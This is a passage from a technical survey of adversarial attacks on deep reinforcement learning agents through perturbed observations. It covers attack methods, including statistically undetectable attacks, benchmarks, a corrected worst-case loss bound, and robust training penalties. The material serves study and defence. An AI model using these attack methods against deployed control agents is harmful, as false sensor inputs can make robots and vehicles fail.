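Against a DQN agent, the director simply names an action â. Writing π for the network's scores for each action, the search then looks for the observation that puts â furthest ahead of every alternative:

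$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[ \pi(\hat a \mid \hat s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \Big]$$

For a robot with continuous actions, the director proposes a target action, and the search brings the agent's action as close to it as the budget allows.

Sun and colleagues proved that an attack divided this way can, in principle, still be as harmful as any other. At least one of the most harmful policies that false observations can produce is on the outer boundary of the set of such policies, where the budget allows no further change in the same direction. The attacker can therefore always push as far as possible and learn only the direction. This makes the learning problem smaller, but PA-AD needs access to the agent's network.

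On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, a twentieth of one brightness step, PA-AD turned the DQN agent's 21-point win into a 21-point defeat, the worst possible score. It was the strongest attack in all 13 Atari comparisons and on three of the four robots, but the learned adversary did more damage to HalfCheetah. Both methods would find the worst case if their training succeeded completely, so at least one of them failed to find it on each robot. Even the lowest number in each column of the table is only an upper limit on what the agent would earn in the worst case.

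### Benchmarks in 2026

Most researchers wrote their own attack code and chose their own budgets, which made results hard to compare. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) provide a common library and test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The agents learned by DQN, PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), and either landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated motorway. The defences filter observations before passing them to an ordinary agent.

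The benchmark uses three gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, as in the early Atari attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps, and a saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes only the few most influential numbers in the observation. The score is the average reward over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the unattacked reward, so 1 means no loss. Among the defenses, smoothing averages the last three observations, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that passed its test.

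| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, spacecraft | FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| DQN, spacecraft | JSMA | 0.92 | 0.89 | −2.03 |
| SAC, spacecraft | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| SAC, motorway | PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The ranking of defences depends on both the attack and the task. Smoothing helped the DQN agent slightly against FGSM but harmed it against JSMA. On the motorway, the attack had no effect on the SAC agent, but smoothing cut its reward by almost half. This contradicts Mohan and colleagues' description of smoothing as consistently strong. The detector did more harm than the attacks in all four rows.

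The PPO agent on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 in every combination, which could mean that it is very robust or that it barely uses its observations. PGD did less damage than FGSM to the DQN agent, although ten steps should do at least as much damage as one. This is probably because each step covers only a tenth of the budget, so a number in the observation reaches its limit only if all ten steps push it the same way. The benchmark does not include RS, a learned adversary or PA-AD, and its attacks take no account of the defence, so its scores probably overstate how robust the agents are and how well the defences work.

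Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, test agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how the world changes and practise inside it. Their benchmark covers four such agents on 20 robot and control tasks with camera images. Its five attacks try to:

- change the agent's distribution of actions, as MAD does
- make its actions more random
- lower its critic's estimate
- distort its memory of the situation
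- make its observations conflict with its own predictions

Random noise again made the agents look far more robust than they were. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, averaged 0.82 out of 1 under noise on one group of ten tasks and 0.35 under the attack on its critic. Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, the strongest attack was lowering the critic's estimate in 32 pairs and making actions more random in 28. The attack that resembles MAD was strongest in only 12, so testing with it alone would usually have overstated the agent's robustness.

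The success of the attack on the critic is surprising, because the attack lowers the value of the false observation, an objective that the 2020 analysis had rejected. It may work because a Dreamer agent's actor and critic use the same internal features. A perturbation that leads the critic to assign those features a low value may also disrupt the actor, even though the critic isn't used to choose the action.

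These agents also carry information from one frame to the next, so the timing of an attack matters. On four tasks, false images in the first half of an episode did more damage than the same number in the second half. Attacking every second frame still did considerable damage, but attacking every fourth frame did little.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also ran attacks that take the defence into account. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most reward against attacks computed without the defence, but lost much of this benefit when the attacker optimised the false image to still work after filtering. Added random noise lost less of its benefit, but only because it had helped little to begin with.

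### Objections to per-coordinate budgets

All these attacks limit either the error in each number or the overall size of the error. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that such limits exclude errors that are more natural and just as harmful. Korkmaz blurred, rotated and shifted the frames of five Atari games, or changed their brightness and contrast, without using any information about the agent. Shifting the picture by one or two pixels made a Pong agent lose every point. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees left the agent with 2 points, compared with 15 under an optimised attack.

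A one-pixel shift can completely change the brightness of a pixel at the edge of an object, so it far exceeds a budget of 1/255. Yet many of these altered frames were closer to the originals than the optimised ones were, by a measure designed to match human perception. Korkmaz also found that agents trained to resist optimised attacks were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of the natural changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that such training limits how well agents generalise.

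The comparison is limited because the optimised attack looked for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action rather than the most harmful change within a budget, so it was not the strongest available attack. The objection applies to the usual choice of perturbation set and to claims of robustness that rest on it, but not to the SA-MDP itself, whose definition accepts any perturbation set, including one made of shifts and rotations. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give only 25 possible images, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The usual choice is quite realistic, though, for a position sensor with a known error in each coordinate.

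*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) objects that limiting an attack's size does not make it hard to notice. Each false observation may look plausible even though the sequence is impossible, such as a pole that swings against the laws of motion. In the paper's tests with a fairly large size limit, an automatic detector caught standard attacks nearly every time. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two simple tasks also recognised most of the attacks.

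One proposal is to limit statistical detectability instead, by requiring the sequence of observations under attack to have nearly the same probability distribution as it would without one. The smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but it also swaps how often each state is reported. If the adversary lies as often as it can without changing these frequencies, the agent's expected reward is still 1/6. In larger tests, volunteers were almost as likely to accept videos of such attacks as they were to accept videos without an attack.

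Detectability matters only if the agent can do something useful after an alarm, such as stop safely or switch to another sensor. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it can, and they count the damage as zero in every episode with an alarm. Without that adjustment, the standard attacks lowered rewards more. An undetectable attack with the same budget has the added constraint of avoiding detection, so against an agent without memory it can never do more harm than the optimal adversary of the SA-MDP.

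## The upper bound on lost performance

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much reward an agent can lose. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an upper bound on the loss any adversary can cause, based on how much the policy's actions can change within the perturbation set. The constant printed in the paper is slightly too small, and even the corrected bound can be hundreds of times larger than the real loss. The theorem is still the basis of the robustness penalty.

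### The theorem

The theorem measures a change in the agent's behaviour by the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.7 after one observation and 0.6 after another, and otherwise steers. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It also means that if we pair random draws from the two distributions so that they agree as often as possible, the actions differ in 10 per cent of the pairs.

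For a policy π and its optimal adversary ν*, Theorem 5 states that

$$\max_{s} \big[ V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) \big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

The left side is the largest loss of value from any state. The right side is α times the largest distance between the action probabilities at a true state s and those at an observation the adversary may show there. The constant α depends on the discount factor and on R_max, the largest absolute reward, but not on the policy.

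A policy that ignores its observations, such as coin-tossing in the three-state world, has a distance of zero, so the theorem correctly implies that an adversary cannot reduce its performance. However, the theorem limits only the loss, and a policy that loses nothing may perform poorly even without an adversary.

### The proof

As in the proof of Theorem 1, the policy π and its adversary ν* can be treated together as one ordinary policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ν*(s)). The loss under attack is therefore the difference in value between π and π′ when neither faces an adversary.

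Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already limited such differences for another purpose. They wanted to be sure that an update during training would not make the new policy much worse than the old one. Their comparison uses the discounted share of time that an agent spends in each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

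The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1, so an average weighted by these shares is an amount per step. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives the discounted total. At γ = 0.99, this means multiplying by 100.

Write R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. In the form that Zhang and colleagues need, the comparison is

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\big) R(s,a)\Big] + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi')[s]\big]$$

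The first term covers the reward that π′ gives up by acting differently in the states that π visits. The second allows for the fact that different actions also lead to different states. The rest of the proof is short:

1. The summed absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities is twice their distance, and no reward is larger than R_max. The first term is therefore at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the average distance.
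2. Adding the second term gives a total factor of 2R_max/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max/(1 − γ)², which simplifies to 2R_max/(1 − γ)².
3. The adversary must choose its observation from B(s), so the average distance cannot exceed the largest distance over all states and allowed observations.

The square in the result comes from multiplying two factors of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the attacked and unattacked agents start in the same state, with their random draws paired as above. If the distance is at most D everywhere, the chance that they first act differently at any given step is at most D. Nothing is lost before that step. After it, the attacked agent can fall behind by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), the gap between the best and worst conceivable futures. Discounting each step's chance of a first difference and adding these up gives at most D/(1 − γ), which contributes the second factor.

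### A missing factor in the printed constant

The 2020 paper gives a different constant:

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

The difference arises because Zhang and colleagues copied the first term of the comparison without the factor 1/(1 − γ). Their proof therefore includes only the reward lost in one step instead of the discounted total. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the constant incorrect and replace it with 2R_max/(1 − γ)².

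The printed version of the bound fails in a world with just two states, "good" and "bad". In the good state, the right action earns +1 and the agent stays there. The wrong action earns −1 and leads to the bad state, where the agent remains forever and every action earns −1. The agent always takes the right action when it observes "good", but takes the wrong one with probability 0.01 when it observes "bad". The adversary may report the good state as bad.

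Take γ = 0.5. Without an attack, the good state is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Under attack, the agent makes the wrong choice with probability 0.01 at each step, and that choice is worth −2 in total. The value V of the good state then satisfies

$$V = 0.99\,(1 + 0.5\,V) + 0.01 \times (-2)$$

This gives V = 0.97/0.505 ≈ 1.9208, a loss of 0.0792. The distance between the two sets of action probabilities is 0.01. The printed constant of 6 gives an upper bound of 0.06, which the agent's loss exceeds. The corrected constant of 8 gives a bound of 0.08.

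The loss here nearly reaches the corrected limit, and it gets closer as the probability of error shrinks. With an error probability of 0.001, the loss is 7.992 times the distance. The loss also approaches the limit at other discount factors, so no smaller constant would hold for every decision process.

The printed constant is too small by a fraction γ(1 − γ) of the corrected one. The shortfall is 25 per cent at γ = 0.5, 9 per cent at γ = 0.9 and only 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, a typical setting for robots and games. Such a small shortfall may be why the error survived. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) repeats the error in a version of the theorem that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) repeats it too. Ying, Zhou and colleagues had already derived the right constant in the appendix of *Towards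 Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), but they presented it as the bound of the 2020 paper and did not mention the difference.

### How small the distance must be

If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, every value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so no agent can lose more than 2R_max/(1 − γ). This limit holds without Theorem 5, which adds information only when its own limit is lower. That requires a distance below 1 − γ. The table assumes R_max = 1.

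| Discount factor γ | Printed α | Corrected α | Largest conceivable loss | Distance needed for a useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | below 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 200 | 20 | below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 200 | below 0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the probability that a false observation changes the agent's action must therefore be below one in a hundred in every state. A useful guarantee requires a much smaller distance. The bound guarantees that an agent with a value of 100 loses no more than 10 points only if the distance is at most 10/20,000 = 0.0005, or one draw in 2,000.

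For a robot whose actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the distance is about 0.4 times the shift in the mean action, measured in standard deviations. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.025 standard deviations, so the random variation in the robot's own actions is 40 times as large as the shift.

The bound is less useful for deterministic policies. A DQN agent either keeps its action or changes it, so the distance is either 0 or 1. If the adversary can change the action in even one state, however unimportant, the maximum is 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit. A DDPG agent's action usually shifts at least slightly with any change in the observation. Even a tiny shift makes the distance 1, because two different deterministic actions do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues handle this by treating the action as if it had random noise added.

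Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the total variation distance because the divergence is easier to compute for normal distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence below 0.0002 guarantees a distance below 0.01.

### How loose the bound can be

The two-state world was designed so that one wrong action ruins all future rewards. In the three-state world, a wrong action loses only one point, so the bound is much higher than the actual loss.

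A policy that takes the right action with probability 0.5 + δ in each state when it observes the true state earns 0.5 + δ points per step on average, so at γ = 0.99 its value is 50 + 100δ from every state. The same false reports that ruined the best ordinary policy swap the two probabilities, so the agent takes the right action with probability 0.5 − δ and the policy's value falls to 50 − 100δ.

The loss is 200δ, exactly 100 times the distance of 2δ between the two sets of action probabilities. The corrected bound allows a loss of 20,000 times the distance, which is 200 times the actual loss.

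| δ | Value without attack | Value under attack | True loss | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 49 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |

When δ is 0.01, the agent loses 2 points. The bound allows a loss of up to 400 points, although an agent that earns between 0 and 1 point per step can never lose more than 100.

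A factor of 2 arises because the bound is proportional to R_max, the largest absolute reward. Rewards in this world lie between 0 and 1, so R_max is 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves the loss unchanged but halves R_max and therefore the bound. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the assumption that one different action could lose the agent all its future reward. Here the next state is worth the same whatever the agent does, so a mistake has no lasting effect.

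Ying and colleagues use this second point to tighten the bound. They measure the gap between the values of the best and worst states under the policy without an attack, which they call the value function range. Writing D for the largest distance under a given adversary, they prove that

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, D \,\big(\max_s V_\pi(s) - \min_s V_\pi(s)\big) + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, D\, R_{\max}$$

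In the three-state example, all states have equal value before the attack, so the first term is zero and the bound is 200 times the distance. Shifting the rewards lowers the bound to 100 times the distance, which is the exact loss. In the two-state world, the range of the value function is as large as possible, and the formula gives the same 0.08 as before.

Another possible way to protect an agent is to reduce the value function range, which lowers this version of the bound even if the agent's actions remain just as easy to change. Ying and colleagues found that losses also depend on this range when the environment's transition probabilities change. Because the values of the best and worst states are hard to estimate, their training method instead keeps the average return of the worst episodes above a set minimum.

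Andam and colleagues derived another bound from the advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. One term measures how bad the actions chosen under attack are in the states that the unattacked agent visits. In the three-state example, that term alone equals the true loss. The bound also has a term for the states that the attacked agent may reach. This second term assumes the worst possible drift into other states and adds at least 9,900 times the distance at γ = 0.99, so knowing which actions are harmful doesn't tighten the bound much.

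### Averaging over the states the agent visits

The maximum over all states in Theorem 5 is hard to use in training because nobody can check every state of a robot or video game. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a sum over the states in recorded episodes. They described this as more practical, but it means their method no longer matches their theorem.

Andam and colleagues closed this gap by proving the bound with an average:

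$$J(\pi) - J(\pi \circ \nu^*) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[ D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\nu^*(s))) \big]$$

J is the expected value at the start of the task. The average covers the states that the agent visits without an attack, although an attack may lead it to others. These states are enough because the attacked agent can reach other states only after acting differently in one of them, and the constant already accounts for all the reward that could be lost as a result of that first difference.

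Suppose the adversary can change a DQN agent's action only in states that account for 0.1 per cent of its discounted time. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the largest possible loss is 200. The bound that uses the maximum is about 20,000, which is useless, while the bound that uses the average is about 20.

During training, the recorded episodes come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated. Andam and colleagues therefore add a term to the bound for the difference between the two. PPO's updates tend to keep this difference small, which is why the result supports using recorded episodes as data. But at γ = 0.99 the term multiplies the difference by 40,000, so the bound doesn't give a useful number for the lost performance.

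### What the bound justifies in training

If training makes the policy's actions change less within the perturbation set, the upper bound on the loss falls in proportion. This is why the robustness penalty discourages such changes, but the penalty's weight does not come from the bound. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight for PPO by trial from six values between 0.003 and 1, whereas a weight based on α would be in the thousands. Correcting α therefore changes neither their algorithms nor their experimental results.

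Achiam and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2017. A penalty with the weight their theorem required would have guaranteed that no update made the agent worse, but at discount factors close to 1 that weight was so large that training might have taken only very small steps. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how far each update could change the policy.

Lowering the upper bound does not necessarily reduce the loss. The distance gives a harmless change of action the same weight as a disastrous one, so training could reduce it mainly where changes did little damage. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty protects an agent.

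*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* illustrates the danger of equating the upper bound with the actual loss. The paper multiplies α by an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, computed from the sizes of its weights, and proves that deleting weights can never raise the resulting bound. The error in α does not affect this comparison, because α is the same before and after pruning. But lowering the bound from 4,000 to 3,000 does not protect an agent that could never lose more than 200. Deleting weights can even make a network more sensitive. If two weights cancel each other's effect, removing one leaves the other's effect in place, while the bound still falls. The paper acknowledges that its worst-case bound can be loose, and it also tests pruned agents against attacks.

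## The training penalty derived from the bound

To lower the limit that Theorem 5 sets on an agent's loss, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on changes of action to the training losses of PPO, DDPG and DQN, and named the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. All three losses have the same form:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_\theta(s, \hat s)$$

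θ stands for the network's weights, and D measures how much the agent's choice of action changes when it observes ŝ instead of s. The theorem takes a maximum over all states, but the penalty sums over states the agent has visited. The weight κ (kappa) replaces the theorem's constant α, and setting κ = 0 recovers the ordinary algorithm.

The false observations ŝ appear only in the penalty, so the agent observes the true state while it collects experience. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar penalties already existed for image classifiers. They contributed a reason to expect that such a penalty also protects an agent's total reward, which depends on a long chain of decisions.

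### PPO: the shift in the mean action

SA-PPO replaces the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions over k action dimensions, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\hat s}|}{|\Sigma_s|} + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}\Sigma_s\big) - k + \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)\Big]$$

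The first three terms compare the spreads of the two distributions. SA-PPO assumes the same spread Σ in every state, which makes the logarithm zero and the trace equal to k, so these terms cancel. Only the shift in the mean action remains:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Suppose a robot's torque at one joint has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a false observation moves its mean by 0.1. The shift is 0.2 standard deviations, so the divergence is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to at most 0.1, and the actual distance is 0.08.

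The penalty uses the divergence itself, without the square root in Pinsker's inequality. Doubling a shift therefore quadruples its penalty, so training puts the most weight on the states where the action shifts most. Very small shifts add almost no penalty, although the theorem's bound grows in proportion to the shift.

### DDPG: the distance between two actions

Because any shift in a DDPG actor's single action gives a total variation distance of 1, Zhang and colleagues measure the distance as if every action had normal noise with standard deviation σ added. If the actions for s and ŝ are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the two noisy policies is

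$$D_{TV} = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{d}{\sigma} \;\approx\; 0.40\,\frac{d}{\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The approximation is accurate for small d and never falls below the exact distance. The 2020 paper instead has √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in front of d/σ, because its Lemma 2 leaves out the factor ½ in the definition of total variation distance. Its penalty for DDPG is

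$$\mathcal R_{\text{DDPG}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2$$

The extra factor of 2 does not affect training, because Zhang and colleagues chose κ by trial and halving κ cancels it. Their algorithm also drops the factor √(2/π)/σ and penalises the distance between the two actions.

The bound on the loss still depends on the noise. More noise makes the two distributions overlap more, which lowers the bound, but it also makes the agent's actions less precise. If the agent runs without noise, the total variation distance returns to 1 for any shift, and Theorem 5 gives no useful guarantee however well the training went.

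### DQN: keeping the top action on top

DQN's total variation distance can only be 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training nothing to follow. SA-DQN instead penalises how close another action comes to overtaking a*, the action that the network rates highest in the true state:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_{s} \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[ Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \big],\; -c \Big\}$$

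Suppose a network rates "up" at 2.0 and "down" at 1.5 on the true frame. The worst allowed false frame lowers "up" to 1.7 and raises "down" to 1.9, so the agent chooses "down" and the penalty is the difference, 0.2. Training then raises "up" relative to "down" on that false frame until "up" leads by a small margin c. Beyond that margin the penalty is flat, as in other hinge losses, so the estimates may still vary within the perturbation set as long as the top action stays the same.

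The hinge protects whichever action the network currently ranks highest, even if that action is wrong. This may be why Zhang and colleagues trained their DQN agents without it for the first 1.5 million of 6 million steps.

### Searching for the largest change

Each penalty requires a search for the allowed observation that changes the agent's choice most. For PPO this is the same maximisation as in the maximal action difference attack, so a plain gradient search again cannot start at the true state. With J for the derivatives of the mean action with respect to the observation, the gradient of the squared shift is

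$$2\,J(\hat s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

At ŝ = s, the last factor is zero.

A tiny actor with two sensor readings shows how a little noise solves this. It has two hidden units, and its output is the first minus the second:

$$\text{action} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At s = (0.5, 0.2), the hidden units equal 0.3 and 0.7, so the action is −0.4. Within a budget of ε = 0.1, both ReLU inputs stay positive, so the action simplifies to −2s₂. An error of δ in the second reading therefore shifts the action by 2δ. The squared shift, 4δ², has slope 8δ, which is zero at the true state, so the search needs a random nudge to start. If the nudge moves δ to 0.01, the slope becomes 0.08, and the search can then climb to the limit of δ = 0.1, where the action has shifted by 0.2.

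SA-PPO and SA-DDPG can do this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to every step:

$$\hat s^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s^{k} + \eta\,\nabla_{\hat s^{k}}\, D_\theta(s,\hat s^{k}) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big]$$

Here η is the step size, ξ is random normal noise, and a smaller β means more noise. The paper mistakenly puts a minus sign before the gradient, which would make the update minimize the change, and some signs in its updates for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG are also wrong. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size ε/10 for PPO and five of size ε/5 for DDPG. SA-DQN can use ordinary projected gradient descent because the gap between two Q-values normally has a non-zero gradient at the true state.

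This kind of search gives only a lower bound on the largest shift. It may stop at a shift of 0.1 when another allowed observation would cause a shift of 0.3. Training then reduces the shifts the search finds, but larger ones may remain.

### Bounding the largest change

Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the maximum over all allowed observations. It does this by replacing the exact relation between the layers of a network with a looser one that is easier to optimise over. If training lowers this bound below the maximum's original value, the true maximum must have fallen too.

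The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. For the tiny actor it gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Value at s | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, s₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second reading, s₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| ReLU(s₁ − s₂) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(s₁ + s₂) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Action | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0 |

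This calculation gives a lowest possible action of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 by combining the smallest value of the first hidden unit with the largest value of the second. These values cannot occur together, because the first unit reaches 0.1 only when s₁ = 0.4 and the second reaches 0.9 only when s₁ = 0.6. Interval bound propagation combines them anyway because it treats the hidden units as independent, although both depend on the same reading. The action equals −2s₂ throughout the perturbation set, so its true range is −0.6 to −0.2.

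The computed range contains the true one, as it must, but is twice as wide. The largest shift appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.2, so a squared penalty would be four times too high. Errors like this can build up from layer to layer. The penalty may then make a network less sensitive than it needs to be. Zhang and colleagues also cite reports that training with these intervals alone is unstable.

They therefore combined interval bound propagation with a second, tighter method that works backwards from the output, describing it by linear functions of the inputs. For the tiny actor, s₁ cancels out and the method finds the exact range. It becomes inexact when a ReLU's input may be either positive or negative. If that input ranges from −1 to 1, for example, a relaxation can allow every point in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At an input of 0, the triangle includes outputs up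 to 0.5, although the real output is 0.

The tighter method can take about three times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. This matters little for robots, since their networks are small and most of the training time goes into simulation. The slowdown was noticeable on Atari games, where training on one graphics card took roughly 15 hours for DQN, 40 hours for SA-DQN with a gradient search and 50 hours for SA-DQN with convex relaxation.

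### One update of SA-DDPG

DDPG stores its experience in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. One round of SA-DDPG with SGLD runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the true state, takes the actor's action plus some exploration noise, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps.
3. It updates the critic as in ordinary DDPG, moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)). Here Q′ and π′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, which keep the target stable.
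4. For each state s in the batch, it runs five SGLD steps to find an observation ŝ that moves the actor's output far from π(s).
5. It updates the actor to raise Q(s, π(s)) − κ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖, averaged over the batch.
6. It moves the two copies 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current networks.

Only steps 4 and 5 differ from ordinary DDPG. Step 5 trains the actor to balance estimated value against stability. If κ = 30, an action shift of 0.2 adds as much to the actor's loss as a 6-point drop in the Q-value. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 30 to 1,000 for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but only 0.1 to 3 for two simpler tasks. They did not rescale DDPG's Q-values, so the right weight depends on the size of the task's rewards. For SA-DQN, they tried weights from 0.005 to 0.02.

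The budget ε starts at zero during training and rises gradually. At ε = 0 the perturbation set contains only the true state, so the penalty cannot change what the agent learns about moving. A large penalty from the beginning could favour an actor that gives nearly the same output everywhere, which is perfectly stable but useless. The schedules were:

| Algorithm | Before the rise | Rise to full budget | At full budget |
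|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | none | first three-quarters of training | last quarter |
| SA-DDPG | 1 million steps | 0.5 million steps | 0.5 million steps |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million steps | 4 million steps | 0.5 million steps |

### Results on simulated robots

The 2020 experiments covered three robots trained with PPO and five control tasks trained with DDPG. Apart from κ and the ε schedule, Zhang and colleagues kept the settings they used for the ordinary algorithms, so SA-PPO did not benefit from extra tuning. They attacked each agent in five ways: with random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa (RS) and a mixture of the last two. Each cell in the table gives the natural reward, then the lowest reward under any of these attacks, averaged over 50 episodes. The adversarial training column shows agents that were attacked in half of their training steps.

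| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Penalty with SGLD | Penalty with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4912 / 2468 | 4487 / 2076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1487 / 142 | 1522 / 31 | 2186 / 2007 | 2254 / 1820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3302 / 606 | 2694 / 41 | 3068 / 1609 | 3128 / 1202 |
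| Walker2d, DDPG | 1870 / 790 | 1818 / 837 | 3318 / 1210 | 4540 / 1986 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 1000 / 92 | 1000 / 39 | 1000 / 423 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −25.8 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |

The penalty raised the reward under attack on every task. The Humanoid agent trained with SGLD kept 92 per cent of its natural reward under the strongest attack, while the ordinary agent kept 17 per cent. On Ant, SA-DDPG with SGLD also kept 92 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for DDPG. Protection was much weaker on Hopper, where the best SA-PPO agent still lost about 60 per cent of its reward.

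For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median attack reward. For PPO, they trained at least 15 agents per method, and the typical SA-PPO agent was more robust than the typical PPO agent. The advantage on Humanoid also held across these runs. A single agent's reward could still vary widely between episodes. The SA-DDPG agent with convex relaxation on Walker2d averaged a reward of 1,986 under attack, with a standard deviation of 1,993.

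Convex relaxation guarantees an upper bound on the change in action, but it did not always produce a more robust agent than SGLD. SGLD did better on all three PPO tasks and on Ant and Hopper with DDPG, while convex relaxation did better on the pendulum and on Walker2d with DDPG. A looser upper bound can apparently harm training as much as a search that misses some changes.

These results depended heavily on the choice of attack. The SA-PPO agent with SGLD on Walker2d earned 4,756 under MAD but only 2,606 under RS. MAD maximises the shift that SA-PPO learns to keep small, so testing such an agent only with MAD can overstate its robustness. Under RS, fairly small shifts could still do harm.

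### Results on Atari games

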